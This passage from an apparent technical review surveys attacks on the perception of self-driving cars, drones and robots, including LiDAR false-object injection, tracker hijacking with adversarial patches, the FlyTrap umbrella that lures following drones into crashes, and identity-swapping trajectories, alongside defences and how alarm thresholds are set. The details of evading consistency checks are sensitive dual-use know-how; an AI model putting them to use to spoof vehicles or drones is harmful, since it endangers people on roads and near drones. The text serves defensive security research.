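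A designer could make the rule stricter, for example by trusting an object only after it has appeared in five of the last ten scans. A single false scan would then have no effect, but the car would react to every real object at least 0.4 seconds late. At 60 km/h, it travels almost 7 metres in that time. If a child ran out from behind a van, the delay could be more dangerous than the attack.

### Injection over many scans

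Cho and colleagues tested ADoPT only on objects injected into a single scan, but an attacker has good reason to continue for longer. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, a 2025 simulation study, even brief false objects could trigger unsafe braking, but how consistently an object persisted affected the controllers more than how accurately the attacker placed it.

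The attacker also does not have to make the object appear close to the car. Zhang and colleagues consider a sudden false object within 5 metres difficult to create against modern sensors, whereas a moving one farther away, sustained over many scans, is feasible with existing equipment. This easier attack is also harder for a history check to catch, because real objects routinely come into range at 70 metres and a false one that first appears there is not suspicious. By the time it is 20 metres away, it has a long and consistent history.

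Sato and colleagues produced such an object on a test road by injecting a wall at a fixed place in front of a car driving at 60 km/h. The table compares the average number of false points at each distance with the number expected from a real wall, assuming it returned 248 points at 55 metres and the count grew with the inverse square of distance.

| Distance to false wall | False points measured | Points expected from a real wall |
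|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 248 | 248 |
| 40–50 m | 623 | 370 |
| 30–40 m | 897 | 610 |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 | 1,200 |
| 10–20 m | 676 | 3,300 |
| 0–10 m | 410 | 30,000 |

The last expected figure is too high, because a wall that close would extend beyond the LiDAR's view, but the trend is clear. The false wall became denser as the car approached, as a real one would, until it was about 20 metres away. It then became sparser, when a real wall would have kept getting denser. A check on how an object's point count changes could detect this, but at 60 km/h the car needs those last 20 metres to brake. A sensor that rejects pulses it did not emit could also block the false points before they reached the history check.

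Using several scans to detect objects differs from checking the objects' history, and it can even help the attacker. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks on nine object detectors, using 195 real driving sequences. Each attack lasted 32 scans, or 3.2 seconds. The false car either stayed at a fixed place on the road while the victim approached it or kept a constant distance from the victim. The fixed car fooled every detector more often than the car that kept a constant distance.

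The version of the CenterPoint detector that uses one scan at a time detected the densest fixed false car in 32% of cases, while the version that combines four scans detected it in 45%. The most vulnerable detector, which combines eight, detected it in 54%. Detectors that combine scans use the earlier ones to fill in missing detail, so a false object that persists across scans gives them more false detail.

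Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem. Developers often copy cars from one scan and paste them into another to give a detector more examples, even where the result is physically impossible. A detector trained this way learns to accept pasted cars, and injected cars look much like them. To test whether memory was the cause, the team gave one detector a module that predicts which space should be occupied before the detector looks for objects. The module reduced the success rate of attacks that hide objects by up to about 5 percentage points, but usually made attacks that inject false objects slightly more successful. This is indirect evidence that training contributes.

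### When the history is already false

A history check uses earlier scans as evidence, so a false object that passes once can help later false objects pass. ADoPT missed 2.8% of dense false cars. If its errors were independent, an attacker who injected a false car into 32 consecutive scans would have a 60% chance of at least one miss. The points from the missed scan would then enter the history, so the same false car would no longer look new in the next scan.

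Cho and colleagues suggest deleting false points as soon as the software detects them, to keep them out of the history. But with a delay of 2.1 seconds, another 21 scans arrive before the first decision, and the software would have to keep all of them out of the history until it had checked them. A designer could instead mark a suspicious object as unconfirmed, and let it count as history only after a camera or radar had also detected it. This would prevent earlier LiDAR detections of the object from being used on their own to confirm later ones, but the check would depend on a second sensor.

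The detectors in *ATLAS* recovered quickly from falsified earlier scans because they rely mainly on the newest scan. When an attack removed points from a 40-degree sector, the four-scan version of CenterPoint missed the target in about 47% of cases if only the newest scan was attacked, and in about 90% if all four were. Once the newest scan was clean, it missed the target in about 15% of cases, even though the other three scans were still falsified. A check that relies more on earlier scans would catch sudden changes more often but would probably take longer to recover.

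### Objects that disappear

A history check can also detect an attack that hides a real object. If the car has tracked a van for three seconds and the van vanishes, the software can check what the LiDAR now measures in that direction. If the van drove away, the pulses return from the road or buildings behind it, whereas an attacker who floods the receiver makes the points scatter at random or disappear. Sato and colleagues expect this scatter to be easy to detect, for example by measuring the disorder of the points.

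This works only if the car detected the van before the attack, which it may not have if the attack started from 110 metres away, as in the road tests. Earlier scans are also of limited help when an attack removes nearly all the points. In *ATLAS*, an attack on a 20-degree sector made every detector miss the target in at least 94% of cases. An attack on a 60-degree sector leaves about a tenth of the points, and the miss rate was 77% for the one-scan version of CenterPoint and 59% for the four-scan version. These figures include targets that the detectors would have missed without an attack.

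The sensor's raw timing data can help recover some of the objects hidden by a flood of attack pulses. PULSAR-Net, which separates real echoes from attack pulses in the full waveform, recovered at least 82% of the hidden vehicles in simulated tests by Yoshida and colleagues. It needs only the current scan, so it can help even when the object is absent from earlier scans. The recovered points could also help maintain an existing track for the history check to use.

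### Mirrors and malware

Some false objects move in a physically consistent way from scan to scan. If a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a flat mirror 20 metres ahead, its reflection appears 40 metres away and approaches at 20 metres per second. A motion check could not distinguish this reflection from a real car approaching at the same speed. Pulse fingerprinting also accepts the reflection, because the returns come from the LiDAR's own pulses.

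Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, published a defence in November 2026 that combines geometry with history. It looks for large flat surfaces that could be mirrors and tests whether other points lie behind them. If the surface passes through a point m₀ and faces in the direction n, the line from the LiDAR to a return at p crosses the surface's plane at

x = λp, where λ = (m₀ · n) / (p · n)

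The return is suspicious if λ is between 0 and 1 and x lies within the edges of the surface. Suppose a board stands 10 metres ahead, facing the LiDAR, and extends 1 metre to each side. A return 16 metres ahead and 1.2 metres to the side has λ = 10/16, so its line crosses the board 0.75 metres from the centre. If the board is opaque, it blocks the direct path to that point, so the pulse must have bounced off the board. If the return were 2.4 metres to the side instead, its line would cross the board's plane 1.5 metres from the centre and miss the board, so the return would pass the test.

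Light that reaches an object by way of a mirror reflects off the mirror on the way out and again on the way back, so a mirror that reflects 80% of the light leaves 64% of the original strength. MirrorGuard uses the weaker return as further evidence and confirms the false object over several scans before deleting its points. This delays only the points behind a suspected mirror, so the car can react to everything else without waiting.

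In nine recordings of a real mirror attack, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the false vehicle's points, and 98.3% of the points it removed were false. It took 59 milliseconds per scan on an ordinary processor, far less time than ADoPT. In simulated drives, an undefended car running Autoware always stopped for the false object, and MirrorGuard prevented every one of these stops. Bouferroum and colleagues designed MirrorGuard for flat, stationary mirrors that are large and bright enough to detect, and did not cover curved or moving mirrors, bad weather or attacks that hide objects.

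An attack from inside the LiDAR is harder to detect. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes malware in the sensor that a light signal can activate from a distance. Because the malware writes the points, it can give a false object the right density and brightness and make it move smoothly from scan to scan. The object's history would then look normal in any check that uses only the LiDAR's output, so exposing it would require a reference from outside the LiDAR.

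## Checking the motion of objects tracked by a camera

A temporal consistency check on ordinary camera images uses the boxes that a detector draws around objects, because the camera produces no point cloud to compare with earlier scans. A tracker links these boxes across frames into tracks, and software can test whether each track moves as its object should.

### How a tracker links boxes

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design of a tracker. Each track has a Kalman filter that estimates the object's position and velocity in the image and predicts where its bounding box will be in the next frame. The tracker then calculates the overlap (IoU) between every predicted box and every detected one, and finds the set of pairs that overlap best. Each filter uses the detected box it was paired with to correct its estimate.

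If a car's box is 100 pixels wide and the detector finds it 10 pixels to the side of the prediction, the IoU is 90/110, or 0.82, so the two boxes clearly match. A box 90 pixels away has an IoU of 10/190, or 0.05, and probably belongs to another object.

Two counters filter out brief errors. The tracker starts a new track only after the detector has found the object in several frames, and deletes a track only after a longer run of frames without a match. Jia and colleagues cite recommended settings of 6 and 60 frames for a camera that records 30 frames a second. With these settings, a false object that lasts three frames does not start a track, and a real car that the detector misses for a second keeps its track.

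To make the tracker drop a car by hiding it from the detector, an attacker has to succeed in 60 frames in a row. If frames were independent, an attack that worked in 98% of them would succeed in all 60 only 30% of the time.

### Redirecting a track with a few false frames

Jia and colleagues introduced tracker hijacking, an attack that moves an object's track instead of erasing it. A patch suppresses the car's real bounding box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the predicted box enough to be matched to the track, and the filter treats the shift as motion.

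For example, three false frames might leave the filter with a box 60 pixels to the right of the real car, moving right at 20 pixels per frame. When the attack stops, the detector finds the real car again, but the predicted box is now 80 pixels away from it, so the IoU is 20/180, or 0.11. A tracker that requires an IoU of at least 0.3 treats the real car as a new object.

The tracker's counters then prolong the error, because the old track can drift without a match for 60 frames, or two seconds, and the real car gets a new track only after six frames. If the false track drifts into the lane, a parked car seems to pull out, and the victim may brake hard. If it drifts out of the lane, the car ahead disappears from the tracker's output for at least 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 60 km/h travels 3.3 metres.

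Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of road videos. It needed two to three false frames on average. With three, it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time. The tests used recorded video, so they show a weakness in the tracker but don't measure how reliably a printed patch would exploit it on a road.

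### PercepGuard: does the object move like its label?

A detector labels an object by its appearance, and a tracker follows its motion, but ordinary systems do not check whether the label fits the motion. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) uses this check to detect attacks that change an object's label. Its system, PercepGuard, predicts the label from the motion alone and raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label.

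PercepGuard describes each box by the position of its centre, its height and its width:

b_i = (x_i, y_i, h_i, w_i)

A recurrent neural network reads the boxes in order. At each frame, it combines the new box with a summary of the earlier ones:

g_i = R(b_i, g_{i−1})

A final layer turns the latest summary into a probability for each label, such as 78% for a car and 5% for a person. The network learns, for instance, that the boxes around people are usually tall and narrow and move towards the edge of the image as the car passes. The network doesn't receive the pixels, so the check doesn't depend on whether the attacker used a sticker, a screen or a projector.

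Man and colleagues found that five frames were enough for a decision, which they convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their training videos had only five frames a second, so five frames covered 0.8 seconds of motion. An engineer with a faster camera should test whether five frames still contain enough movement.

On normal driving videos, PercepGuard had a false alarm rate of 5% per object. If the errors were independent, a scene with ten objects would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A car would therefore need further evidence, such as several alarms in a row, before it braked. The network also needs suitable training data. When the team trained it only on simulated driving and tested it on real videos, the false alarm rate rose to 17%.

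### Adding the car's own speed

When the attacker did not know about the check, PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of attacks that made a car look like a person. An attacker who knows about the check can also reshape the car's bounding box to be tall and narrow. The attack works best when the victim follows another car at a steady speed, because the box then hardly moves in the image, much like that of a pedestrian in front of a stopped car.

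The victim's speed resolves the ambiguity. If the victim is driving at 48 km/h and the object ahead stays the same size in the image, the object must also be moving at about 48 km/h, which is too fast for a pedestrian. Man and colleagues therefore also gave the network the victim's velocity and the object's relative velocity, as measured by LiDAR or radar.

The table shows how many adaptive attacks PercepGuard detected. The patches covered 60 by 60 pixels of a 416 by 416 image.

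| What the attacker changes | Detected using boxes only | Detected using boxes and velocities |
|---|---|---|
| A patch in the camera image | 85.7% | 99.4% |
| More than half of the camera image | 42.4% | 96.9% |
| A patch and the relative velocity | – | 97.9% |
| A patch and the car's own speed | – | 85.3% |
| A patch and both velocities | – | 72.7% |

The improvement is large, but the results for boxes alone come from real driving videos, while those in the other column come from a simulator. Forging the relative velocity helps the attacker little, because the network can already infer it from changes in the box's size. The car's own speed is more valuable, and an attacker normally has to get within a few centimetres of the wheel sensor to forge it.

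For a physical test, the team mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a truck and drove behind it. They also tried a projector on the dashboard of the car behind. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses happened when the vehicles were moving at about 3 km/h, a normal walking speed.

PercepGuard detected every adaptive attack in the physical test, partly because the real screen and projector made the bounding boxes jump about. But these attacks used patches equivalent to 20 by 20 pixels, and adaptive patches of that size had also failed nearly every time in the digital tests. Man and colleagues estimate that the more effective 60-pixel patch would need a 120-inch outdoor screen costing about $40,000.

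### VOGUES: are the object's parts where the box is?

PercepGuard can detect a car with the wrong label, but a hijacked track usually has the correct label. If the false box drifts sideways like a car changing lanes, its motion also fits that label. In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) moved tracks 200 pixels left or right in this way, and PercepGuard detected none of the attacks.

Their own defence, VOGUES, uses a pose estimator, a neural network that locates an object's parts in the image independently of the tracker. It finds points such as the head and limbs on a person, and up to 20 points such as the wheels and bumpers on a vehicle. The software draws a box around each set of parts and tries to pair every such box with exactly one tracked box of the same class. Paired boxes must have an IoU of at least 0.5.

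VOGUES raises an alarm if a tracked box contains no object parts, such as a pedestrian's head and limbs, or if it finds parts that have no track. Both happen when a hijacked track has moved away from a pedestrian. Parts without a track also reveal an attack that hides an object from the detector. However, VOGUES cannot detect a realistic false pedestrian that an attacker projects onto a wall, because the picture has a head and limbs in the right places.

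An adaptive attacker might move the parts along with the box, so VOGUES has a second check. A recurrent network compares the latest pose with the poses before it. Attacks on pose estimators often produce poses with unnaturally bent limbs or missing joints, and the network gives a sequence of such poses a low score. The whole system ran at 23 frames a second on a laptop with a modest graphics processor.

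VOGUES detected at least 99.5% of non-adaptive digital attacks. In 101 videos of successful physical attacks, it detected all 32 against pedestrians and about 91% of the 69 against vehicles. Most of the attacks it missed were on distant vehicles in the dark. The false alarm rate was 1.8% for driving images and 3.0% for surveillance images. Muller and colleagues also give an overall rate of 3.3%, which cannot be the average of the two because it is higher than both.

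The results against adaptive attacks depend heavily on what the attacker can change. With no limit on changes to the image, an attacker can always evade VOGUES, but the changes have to be about 50% stronger than in a non-adaptive attack, compared with 22% stronger without the second check. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, 30 times the strength used in earlier work on tracker attacks.

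When Muller and colleagues restricted the changes to surfaces that a projector could reach, 85% of the simulated adaptive attacks still succeeded. These simulations assumed a projector of unlimited brightness. When the attacks used a real projector costing about $200, VOGUES detected every adaptive attack that fooled the tracker. The team estimates that a bright enough projector would cost $13,000 for attacks at night and $375,000 for attacks in daylight.

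These prices are a reasonable argument against projector attacks but have little bearing on printed patterns, which stay visible in sunlight that would wash out a projection.

### Boats that really move like their disguise

The basic version of PercepGuard takes both the label and the motion from the camera, so one attack can change both. A separate sensor can measure the motion instead, but the attacker may then move like the object they are imitating.

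*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studies this problem for ports that need to recognise uncrewed attack boats disguised as civilian ones. A shore camera identifies the type of boat, radar measures its motion, and software checks whether boats of that type normally move that way. The study assumes the disguise has already fooled the camera.

The software applies two limits to each type of boat, one on its speed and one on its closing rate (how fast its distance to the protected site shrinks). For pleasure boats, the limits were 21.9 knots (41 km/h) for speed and 10.9 knots (20 km/h) for closing rate. The closing-rate limit can be lower because pleasure boats often pass a port at speed but seldom head straight for a berth that fast.

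Reifschneider tested the limits on recorded tracks of real boats, replacing the last part of each track with a simulated attack. The table shows results for boats disguised as pleasure craft that began the attack within 4 nautical miles (7.4 km).

| Simulated approach | Flagged by speed | Flagged by closing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
| Direct, 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| Direct, 30 knots | 96% | 99% |
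| Indirect, below both limits | 11% | 27% |

The figures for the indirect approach overstate how well the checks worked, because the real boat's earlier movement caused some alarms. When the simulated boat stayed below both limits from 12 nautical miles out, the checks flagged only 1 run in 30, because it looked and moved like a pleasure craft and there was no mismatch between its appearance and motion to detect.

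The limits still slow the attacker down. A boat that keeps its closing rate below 10.9 knots needs at least 31 minutes to reach the site from 6 nautical miles away. That gives guards more time to inspect it by other means, but only if something else makes them suspicious. A boat that speeds up or turns towards the site at the last moment may trigger an alarm too late to be useful.

Together, the two checks raised false alarms for 4.9% of normal approaches, but for 12.3% of those by pleasure boats. The pleasure boat rate matters more, because a fast attack boat is most likely to imitate a pleasure boat. Both rates are provisional, because the study used vessels' broadcasts of their own positions instead of radar data, and many small boats don't broadcast at all.

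### FlyTrap: pulling a drone closer

Some camera drones follow a person automatically by tracking the size of a box drawn around them in the image. The drone flies forward when the box becomes smaller than it was at the start and backs away when it becomes larger. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits this behaviour with a patterned umbrella. When the person opens it towards the drone, the tracker locks onto a small part of the pattern, so the box shrinks and the drone flies closer.

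The height of the box in pixels is inversely proportional to the person's distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.8 metres tall and 12 metres away has a box 150 pixels high. If the tracker locks onto a part of the umbrella 0.9 metres high, the box shrinks to 75 pixels. The drone then approaches until the box is 150 pixels high again, at 6 metres.

To pull the drone closer still, the pattern has to keep shrinking the part that the tracker follows. Xie and colleagues optimised one version to do this at each stage of the approach. They tested it with full knowledge of the tracker, from starting distances of 6 to 12 metres. For safety, a person carried the drone forward until the box returned to its original size. The progressive pattern brought the drone within half a metre in every trial on the two trackers tested, whereas the ordinary patterns never did.

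The team also tested three commercial drones in flight without knowing how their software worked. The DJI Neo crashed in 60% of its ten flights and the HoverAir X1 in 80% of its ten. The larger DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed, but in 60% of its flights it came within 9 metres, close enough to be caught with a net gun. Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones.

### FlyTrap against three kinds of defence

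Xie and colleagues then tested whether consistency checks would detect the attack. They chose one defence of each of three kinds:

- PercepGuard checks the shape and movement of the tracked box.
- VOGUES checks extra visual evidence, in this case the person's body parts and pose.
- VisionGuard checks the drone's own movement for sudden changes that a false detection might cause.

The team also made a version of the attack designed to pass each defence's consistency check. Against PercepGuard, the false box kept the proportions of a person. Against VOGUES, the pattern also made the object detector and the pose estimator report a person in a steady pose. Against VisionGuard, the box shrank gradually, which kept the drone's flight smooth.

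The table shows alarm rates averaged over four trackers.

| Defence | Normal tracking | Basic attack | Consistency-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% |
| VisionGuard | Alarms at some settings | No separate figure | No alarm at any setting tested |

The consistency-aware attack defeated PercepGuard. PercepGuard's alarm rate under this attack was 2.8%, below its 5% false alarm rate on ordinary driving videos, so no operator could tell such an attack from normal errors. The network was trained on driving scenes, not drone videos, but it handled normal drone tracking well, so the change of setting probably does not explain the failure.

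The result for VOGUES is less clear. It still raised an alarm about half the time, far more often than in normal tracking, but an ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time because the umbrella hides the body parts that VOGUES looks for. Xie and colleagues argue that a useful defence has to tolerate ordinary umbrellas, and one that did so would probably miss this attack too. But a drone could respond to every such alarm by refusing to fly closer, which would do little harm when the umbrella was an ordinary one.

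The results for VOGUES also varied between trackers, from 32% to 78% under the consistency-aware attack. The team had to adapt VOGUES to track one object instead of many, and to retrain its pose check because the original check was not public, so the original system might perform differently.

VisionGuard failed even at settings so sensitive that normal tracking triggered it. The test used only one simulated attack and one normal flight of about 130 frames each, but there is a plausible reason for the failure. VisionGuard relies on false detections that come and go and make the vehicle move abruptly, whereas a single-object tracker follows the pattern steadily.

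Making the attack consistent did not weaken it much. Xie and colleagues scored each pattern by how often it shrank the box past a threshold, averaged over a range of thresholds. For MixFormer, the tracker most vulnerable to the progressive pattern, the score was 78.7% without any constraint, 76.8% when the pattern also had to evade PercepGuard and 69.4% when it had to evade VOGUES. The constraints raised the score for another tracker.

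These tests assumed an attacker who knew both the tracker and the defence. The umbrella that worked on the commercial drones had a simpler, human-like shape and lacked the consistency design. Nobody has yet shown a printed umbrella that both pulls in a commercial drone and evades a check running on that drone.

### Why a consistent false track passes

PercepGuard detected most of the basic FlyTrap attacks because the boxes did not have the shape or movement of a person's. In the consistency-aware version, the boxes looked like those of a person walking steadily away, which is ordinary movement. A motion check has no basis for rejecting a false track that follows the rules of motion.

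Adding more rules makes the attacker's task harder but doesn't remove this limit. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, detects wrong labels by combining several kinds of reasoning, including how an object's texture and behaviour fit its class. Xie and colleagues expect their approach to work against PhySense and against the keypoint check in PhyScout, but they didn't test it against either.

It would be more useful to check the track against a measurement that the pattern cannot influence, such as the distance from a rangefinder. If the box implies that the person is 12 metres away but the rangefinder measures 6, the drone has evidence of an attack, even if the track looks natural. The drone could also stop when the rangefinder measures a fixed minimum distance. With these cross-sensor checks, the attacker would have to deceive the rangefinder as well as the camera.

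### Swapping identities by moving

An attacker can also mislead a tracker without creating a false box. Trackers give each object an identity number. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) shows that a person or car can transfer its number to another by the way it moves. Every box in the image is correct, but the tracker links the boxes to the wrong histories.

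The attack exploits the filter's assumption that objects move at a constant velocity. When the attacker changes speed close to another person, the attacker's predicted box can overlap that person more than it overlaps the attacker. The tracker then assigns the attacker's ID to the other person. A security camera might follow the wrong suspect, and a self-driving car might predict an oncoming car's path from the past motion of a car driving alongside.

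Earlier identity attacks changed the video. Some added several false boxes around the target, and a consistency check could detect the boxes' random movements. The attack by Wang and colleagues leaves the image unaltered, so defences that look for adversarial patches cannot detect it.

In simulation, the attack succeeded every time against SORT, a simple tracker that the attacker fully understood. The same movements succeeded in up to 93% of cases against five trackers more advanced than SORT. These attacks require precise control, which a robot could provide more easily than a person. In real tests, people walked or drove simpler versions of the movements, which succeeded in up to 45% of cases.

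PercepGuard would probably miss a swap between two pedestrians, because both tracks still move like pedestrians. VOGUES would find a complete set of body parts in each box. Nobody has reported testing either defence against this attack.

Comparing appearance could help, since a track that suddenly changes from a red coat to a blue one is suspicious even if its motion is smooth. Some trackers already store a description of each object's appearance for this purpose. This works less well in low-resolution video or when two objects look alike, and an attacker can choose a target in similar clothes. When two people come close together, the software could mark both identities as uncertain until it has enough evidence to tell them apart, instead of assigning one person's history to the other.

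## Setting alarm thresholds and deciding what the robot does next

A robot repeats its checks many times a second and has to respond to each alarm, so a false alarm rate of 1% can be too high even if it looks good in a published test. A designer therefore has to decide how much evidence should trigger an alarm and what the robot should do next.

### False alarms per hour

A robot that runs 10 checks a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% gives 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. A delivery robot that stopped for each one would make little progress. Getting down to one false alarm every ten hours would require a rate of 1 in 360,000 checks.

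Few published tests are long enough to demonstrate such a low rate. If a detector raises no false alarms in N independent checks, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3/N. Showing that it raises fewer than one false alarm per ten hours therefore takes 30 hours of normal operation with none. Wang, Li and Xu tested their robot-arm check on 280 normal frames for each attack and task suite, which is 28 seconds of operation at 10 checks a second.

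One remedy is to respond only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. That gives about one false alarm every 28 hours.

Real errors cluster, however, because a cause such as rain is still present at the next check a tenth of a second later. If the chance of another false alarm right after the first is 50%, the same overall rate of 1% produces 45 runs of three or more every hour. Bad calibration raises the false alarm rate of every check. At 10% per check, the rule would be triggered falsely more than 30 times an hour even if the errors were independent. Engineers should therefore test the whole alarm rule on long recordings that include bad weather, because the false alarm rate of a single check does not predict how often the rule will be triggered falsely.

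### What a later alarm costs

Waiting for three alarms in a row adds 0.2 seconds if the detector catches the attack at every check, and a car at 60 km/h travels 3.3 metres in that time. If the detector catches only half of the attacked readings, three alarms in a row take 14 checks on average, compared with 2 for the first alarm. The car travels 20 metres in the extra 1.2 seconds, which is its whole braking distance at that speed.

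A looser rule, such as three alarms in the last five checks, detects attacks sooner. Against the same attack, it triggers within five checks half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for three alarms in a row. If errors are independent and occur in 1% of checks, it triggers falsely about 0.2 times an hour instead of 0.04. It also works better against an attacker who pauses now and then to break up a run of alarms.

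A cumulative sum catches some slow attacks that stay below the threshold, by adding up small excesses:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + d_t − b)

Here d_t is the mismatch score at check t, and b is an allowance slightly above its normal average. The alarm goes off when S passes a limit. If b is 1.2 and the limit is 6, an attack that holds the score at 2 adds 0.8 per check and triggers the alarm after 8 checks, but an attack that holds it at 1.2 adds nothing and never triggers the alarm.

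In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) used a detector of this type on three real drones and a ground robot. The detector caught persistent false data in all the sensors within 3.3 seconds, but a gradual attack on satellite positioning alone went undetected for 15 to 18 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers at least 150 metres in that time.

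A longer observation window can also reveal attacks that a short one misses. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) deals with spoofing that shifts a whole swarm of drones together, so their relative positions still look right. In straight flight at one time of day, a 10-second window detected at least half of the attacks from transmitters up to 3.4 kilometres away, and a 60-second window did so up to 7.6 kilometres. Turning at 5 degrees per second extended the 10-second range to 5.4 kilometres, so a drone could check a suspected attack sooner by changing course.

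Computing time adds to the delay. In the driving tests by Xu and colleagues, their keypoint check took 66 milliseconds to detect a wrong label, while PercepGuard took 435 milliseconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels about 7 metres. A slow defence can also make a robot update its movements less often, which *Vision-Language-Action Safety* warns can itself cause collisions. Drones have especially little time to spare. According to Zhang and colleagues, the PX4 flight software runs its stabilising controller about 400 times a second, so a 0.2-second wait for confirmation lasts 80 control cycles.

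### Combining several checks

A robot with several checks needs a rule for combining their alarms into one decision. The table assumes three independent checks that run 10 times a second, each with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Alarm rule | False alarms per hour | Detection rate | Detection rate if the attacker evades one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any check | 1,069 | 99% | 96% |
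| At least two checks | 11 | 90% | 64% |
| All three checks | 0.04 | 51% | 0% |

If the robot responds whenever any check raises an alarm, the false alarms of all the checks add up. Requiring all three checks to raise an alarm nearly eliminates false alarms, but an attacker then has to defeat only the weakest check. Voting is a reasonable compromise if the checks are about equally good and fail for different reasons. Two checks that rely on the same camera may both raise false alarms in fog, so their agreement is weak evidence of an attack.

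A weighted score accounts for how reliable each check is. For each check, the software divides the probability of its result during an attack by the probability of that result in normal operation, then multiplies the ratios together. Suppose check A detects 90% of attacks with 1% false alarms, while B and C each detect 50% with 10% false alarms. An alarm from A has a ratio of 0.9/0.01 = 90, and the absence of an alarm from either B or C has a ratio of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If only A raises an alarm, the score is 90 × 0.56 × 0.56, or 28. If only B and C raise alarms, it is 5 × 5 × 0.1, or 2.5. A majority vote would respond only to the second case, although the evidence is much stronger in the first.

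However, an attacker who can evade A also gains more from doing so, because the score falls to a tenth of its value when A raises no alarm. A designer can prevent this by giving every "no alarm" result a ratio of 1, but this causes more false alarms. The ratios also depend on the weather and on the attacks used to measure them, so they may be wrong for a new attack.

DeLorean, which Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues built, confirms each alarm with a second check. It examines how much each estimated quantity, such as altitude or heading, changes between successive readings, and treats a sensor as attacked only if the change exceeds its normal range in two successive comparisons. In simulated wind of 15 km/h, three existing detectors raised false alarms in 15 to 20% of missions, and DeLorean started an unnecessary recovery in 5%. The result is promising, but the test was small. With 20 missions,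 5% is one mission and 20% is four. Unnecessary recoveries under the other methods lengthened missions by more than 10% on average.

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses Bayesian reasoning about alarms to link detection to recovery. The method beat existing ways of estimating a system's state, especially during long attacks and attacks on several sensors. It has been tested only in a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart.

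### Choosing a response

How much evidence a robot needs before responding depends on what the response is. If one check in 1,000 takes place during an attack, a score of 28 gives odds of about 36 to 1 against an attack. Responding then makes sense only if missing an attack would be more than about 36 times as harmful as responding for nothing. That is probably true of easing off the accelerator but may not be true of emergency braking in traffic. A robot can therefore use a low threshold for mild responses and a higher one for drastic ones.

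The mildest response is to ignore the suspect sensor, if the others can replace it. A self-driving car can navigate without satellite positioning for a while, but a drone cannot stay stable for long without its motion sensors. The software also has to identify which sensor to ignore, and ignoring it leaves the robot with less protection against a second attack.

The software can also rebuild the missing data from earlier readings, the robot's commands and a model of how it moves. Nagata and colleagues replace a LiDAR position with dead reckoning, and PULSAR-Net reconstructs jammed scans. Because dead reckoning drifts, the robot can rely on it only briefly. If the error reaches 1 metre after 14 seconds, a car with 1 metre to spare on each side has to stop by then. From 60 km/h, gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared takes about 8 seconds, so the car should start braking within about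 6 seconds.

Rebuilding or removing data may also come too late to save the task. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) reports that an adversarial patch can affect a robot arm even after the patch is gone, and studies how recovery depends on when the intervention happens. In *RECLAIM* (2026), repairing the affected image regions gave task success rates of 38 to 55% across four patch attacks.

Slowing down gives the robot time to collect more evidence and shortens its braking distance. A car that needs 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h needs only 5 from 30 km/h. But according to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the perception software in robots controlled by AI models rarely passes its uncertainty on to planning and control, so these robots often act aggressively when they should slow down or look again.

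When two sensors disagree and the robot cannot tell which is wrong, it can choose a movement that is safe in either case. For example, if a car's camera puts an obstacle at 20 metres and its LiDAR puts it at 30, the car should brake for the nearer one. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) describes a controller designed to guarantee safety during sensor spoofing. In tests, the controller kept a real drone out of unsafe regions while one of the drone's two sensor units was under attack.

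Handing control to a person works best once the robot has reached a state it can hold safely. If a remote operator needs 10 seconds to understand the situation, a car at 60 km/h travels 167 metres before anyone takes over. The operator also needs to know which data to distrust, because the attack may be present in the video feed.

### Recovery on drones and ground robots

DeLorean keeps a short history of the robot's state and uses it to replace the data from attacked sensors, while the remaining sensors continue to guide the robot. In one test, a drone that ignored all its sensors after an alarm climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 and landed 15 metres from its destination. In a similar flight with DeLorean, the drone stayed within 1.5 metres of its planned path during take-off and landed at its destination.

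The history is useful only if it predates the attack. DeLorean records it in blocks of 15 to 18.5 seconds and, after an alarm, discards the current block and uses the previous one. Each block is longer than the longest detection delay, but an attack can still contaminate the previous block if it begins near the end of that block and triggers the alarm in the next. In a simulated flight, a gradually increasing attack contaminated the history and moved the drone 3.3 metres off course before the alarm. The drone still recovered because the contamination was small.

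*SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) trained a separate recovery controller to obey the mission's limits, such as a minimum altitude and a 5-metre distance from obstacles. This controller takes over when an alarm is raised and returns control afterwards. A version that flew the drone all the time took four times as long to train and three times as long to recover.

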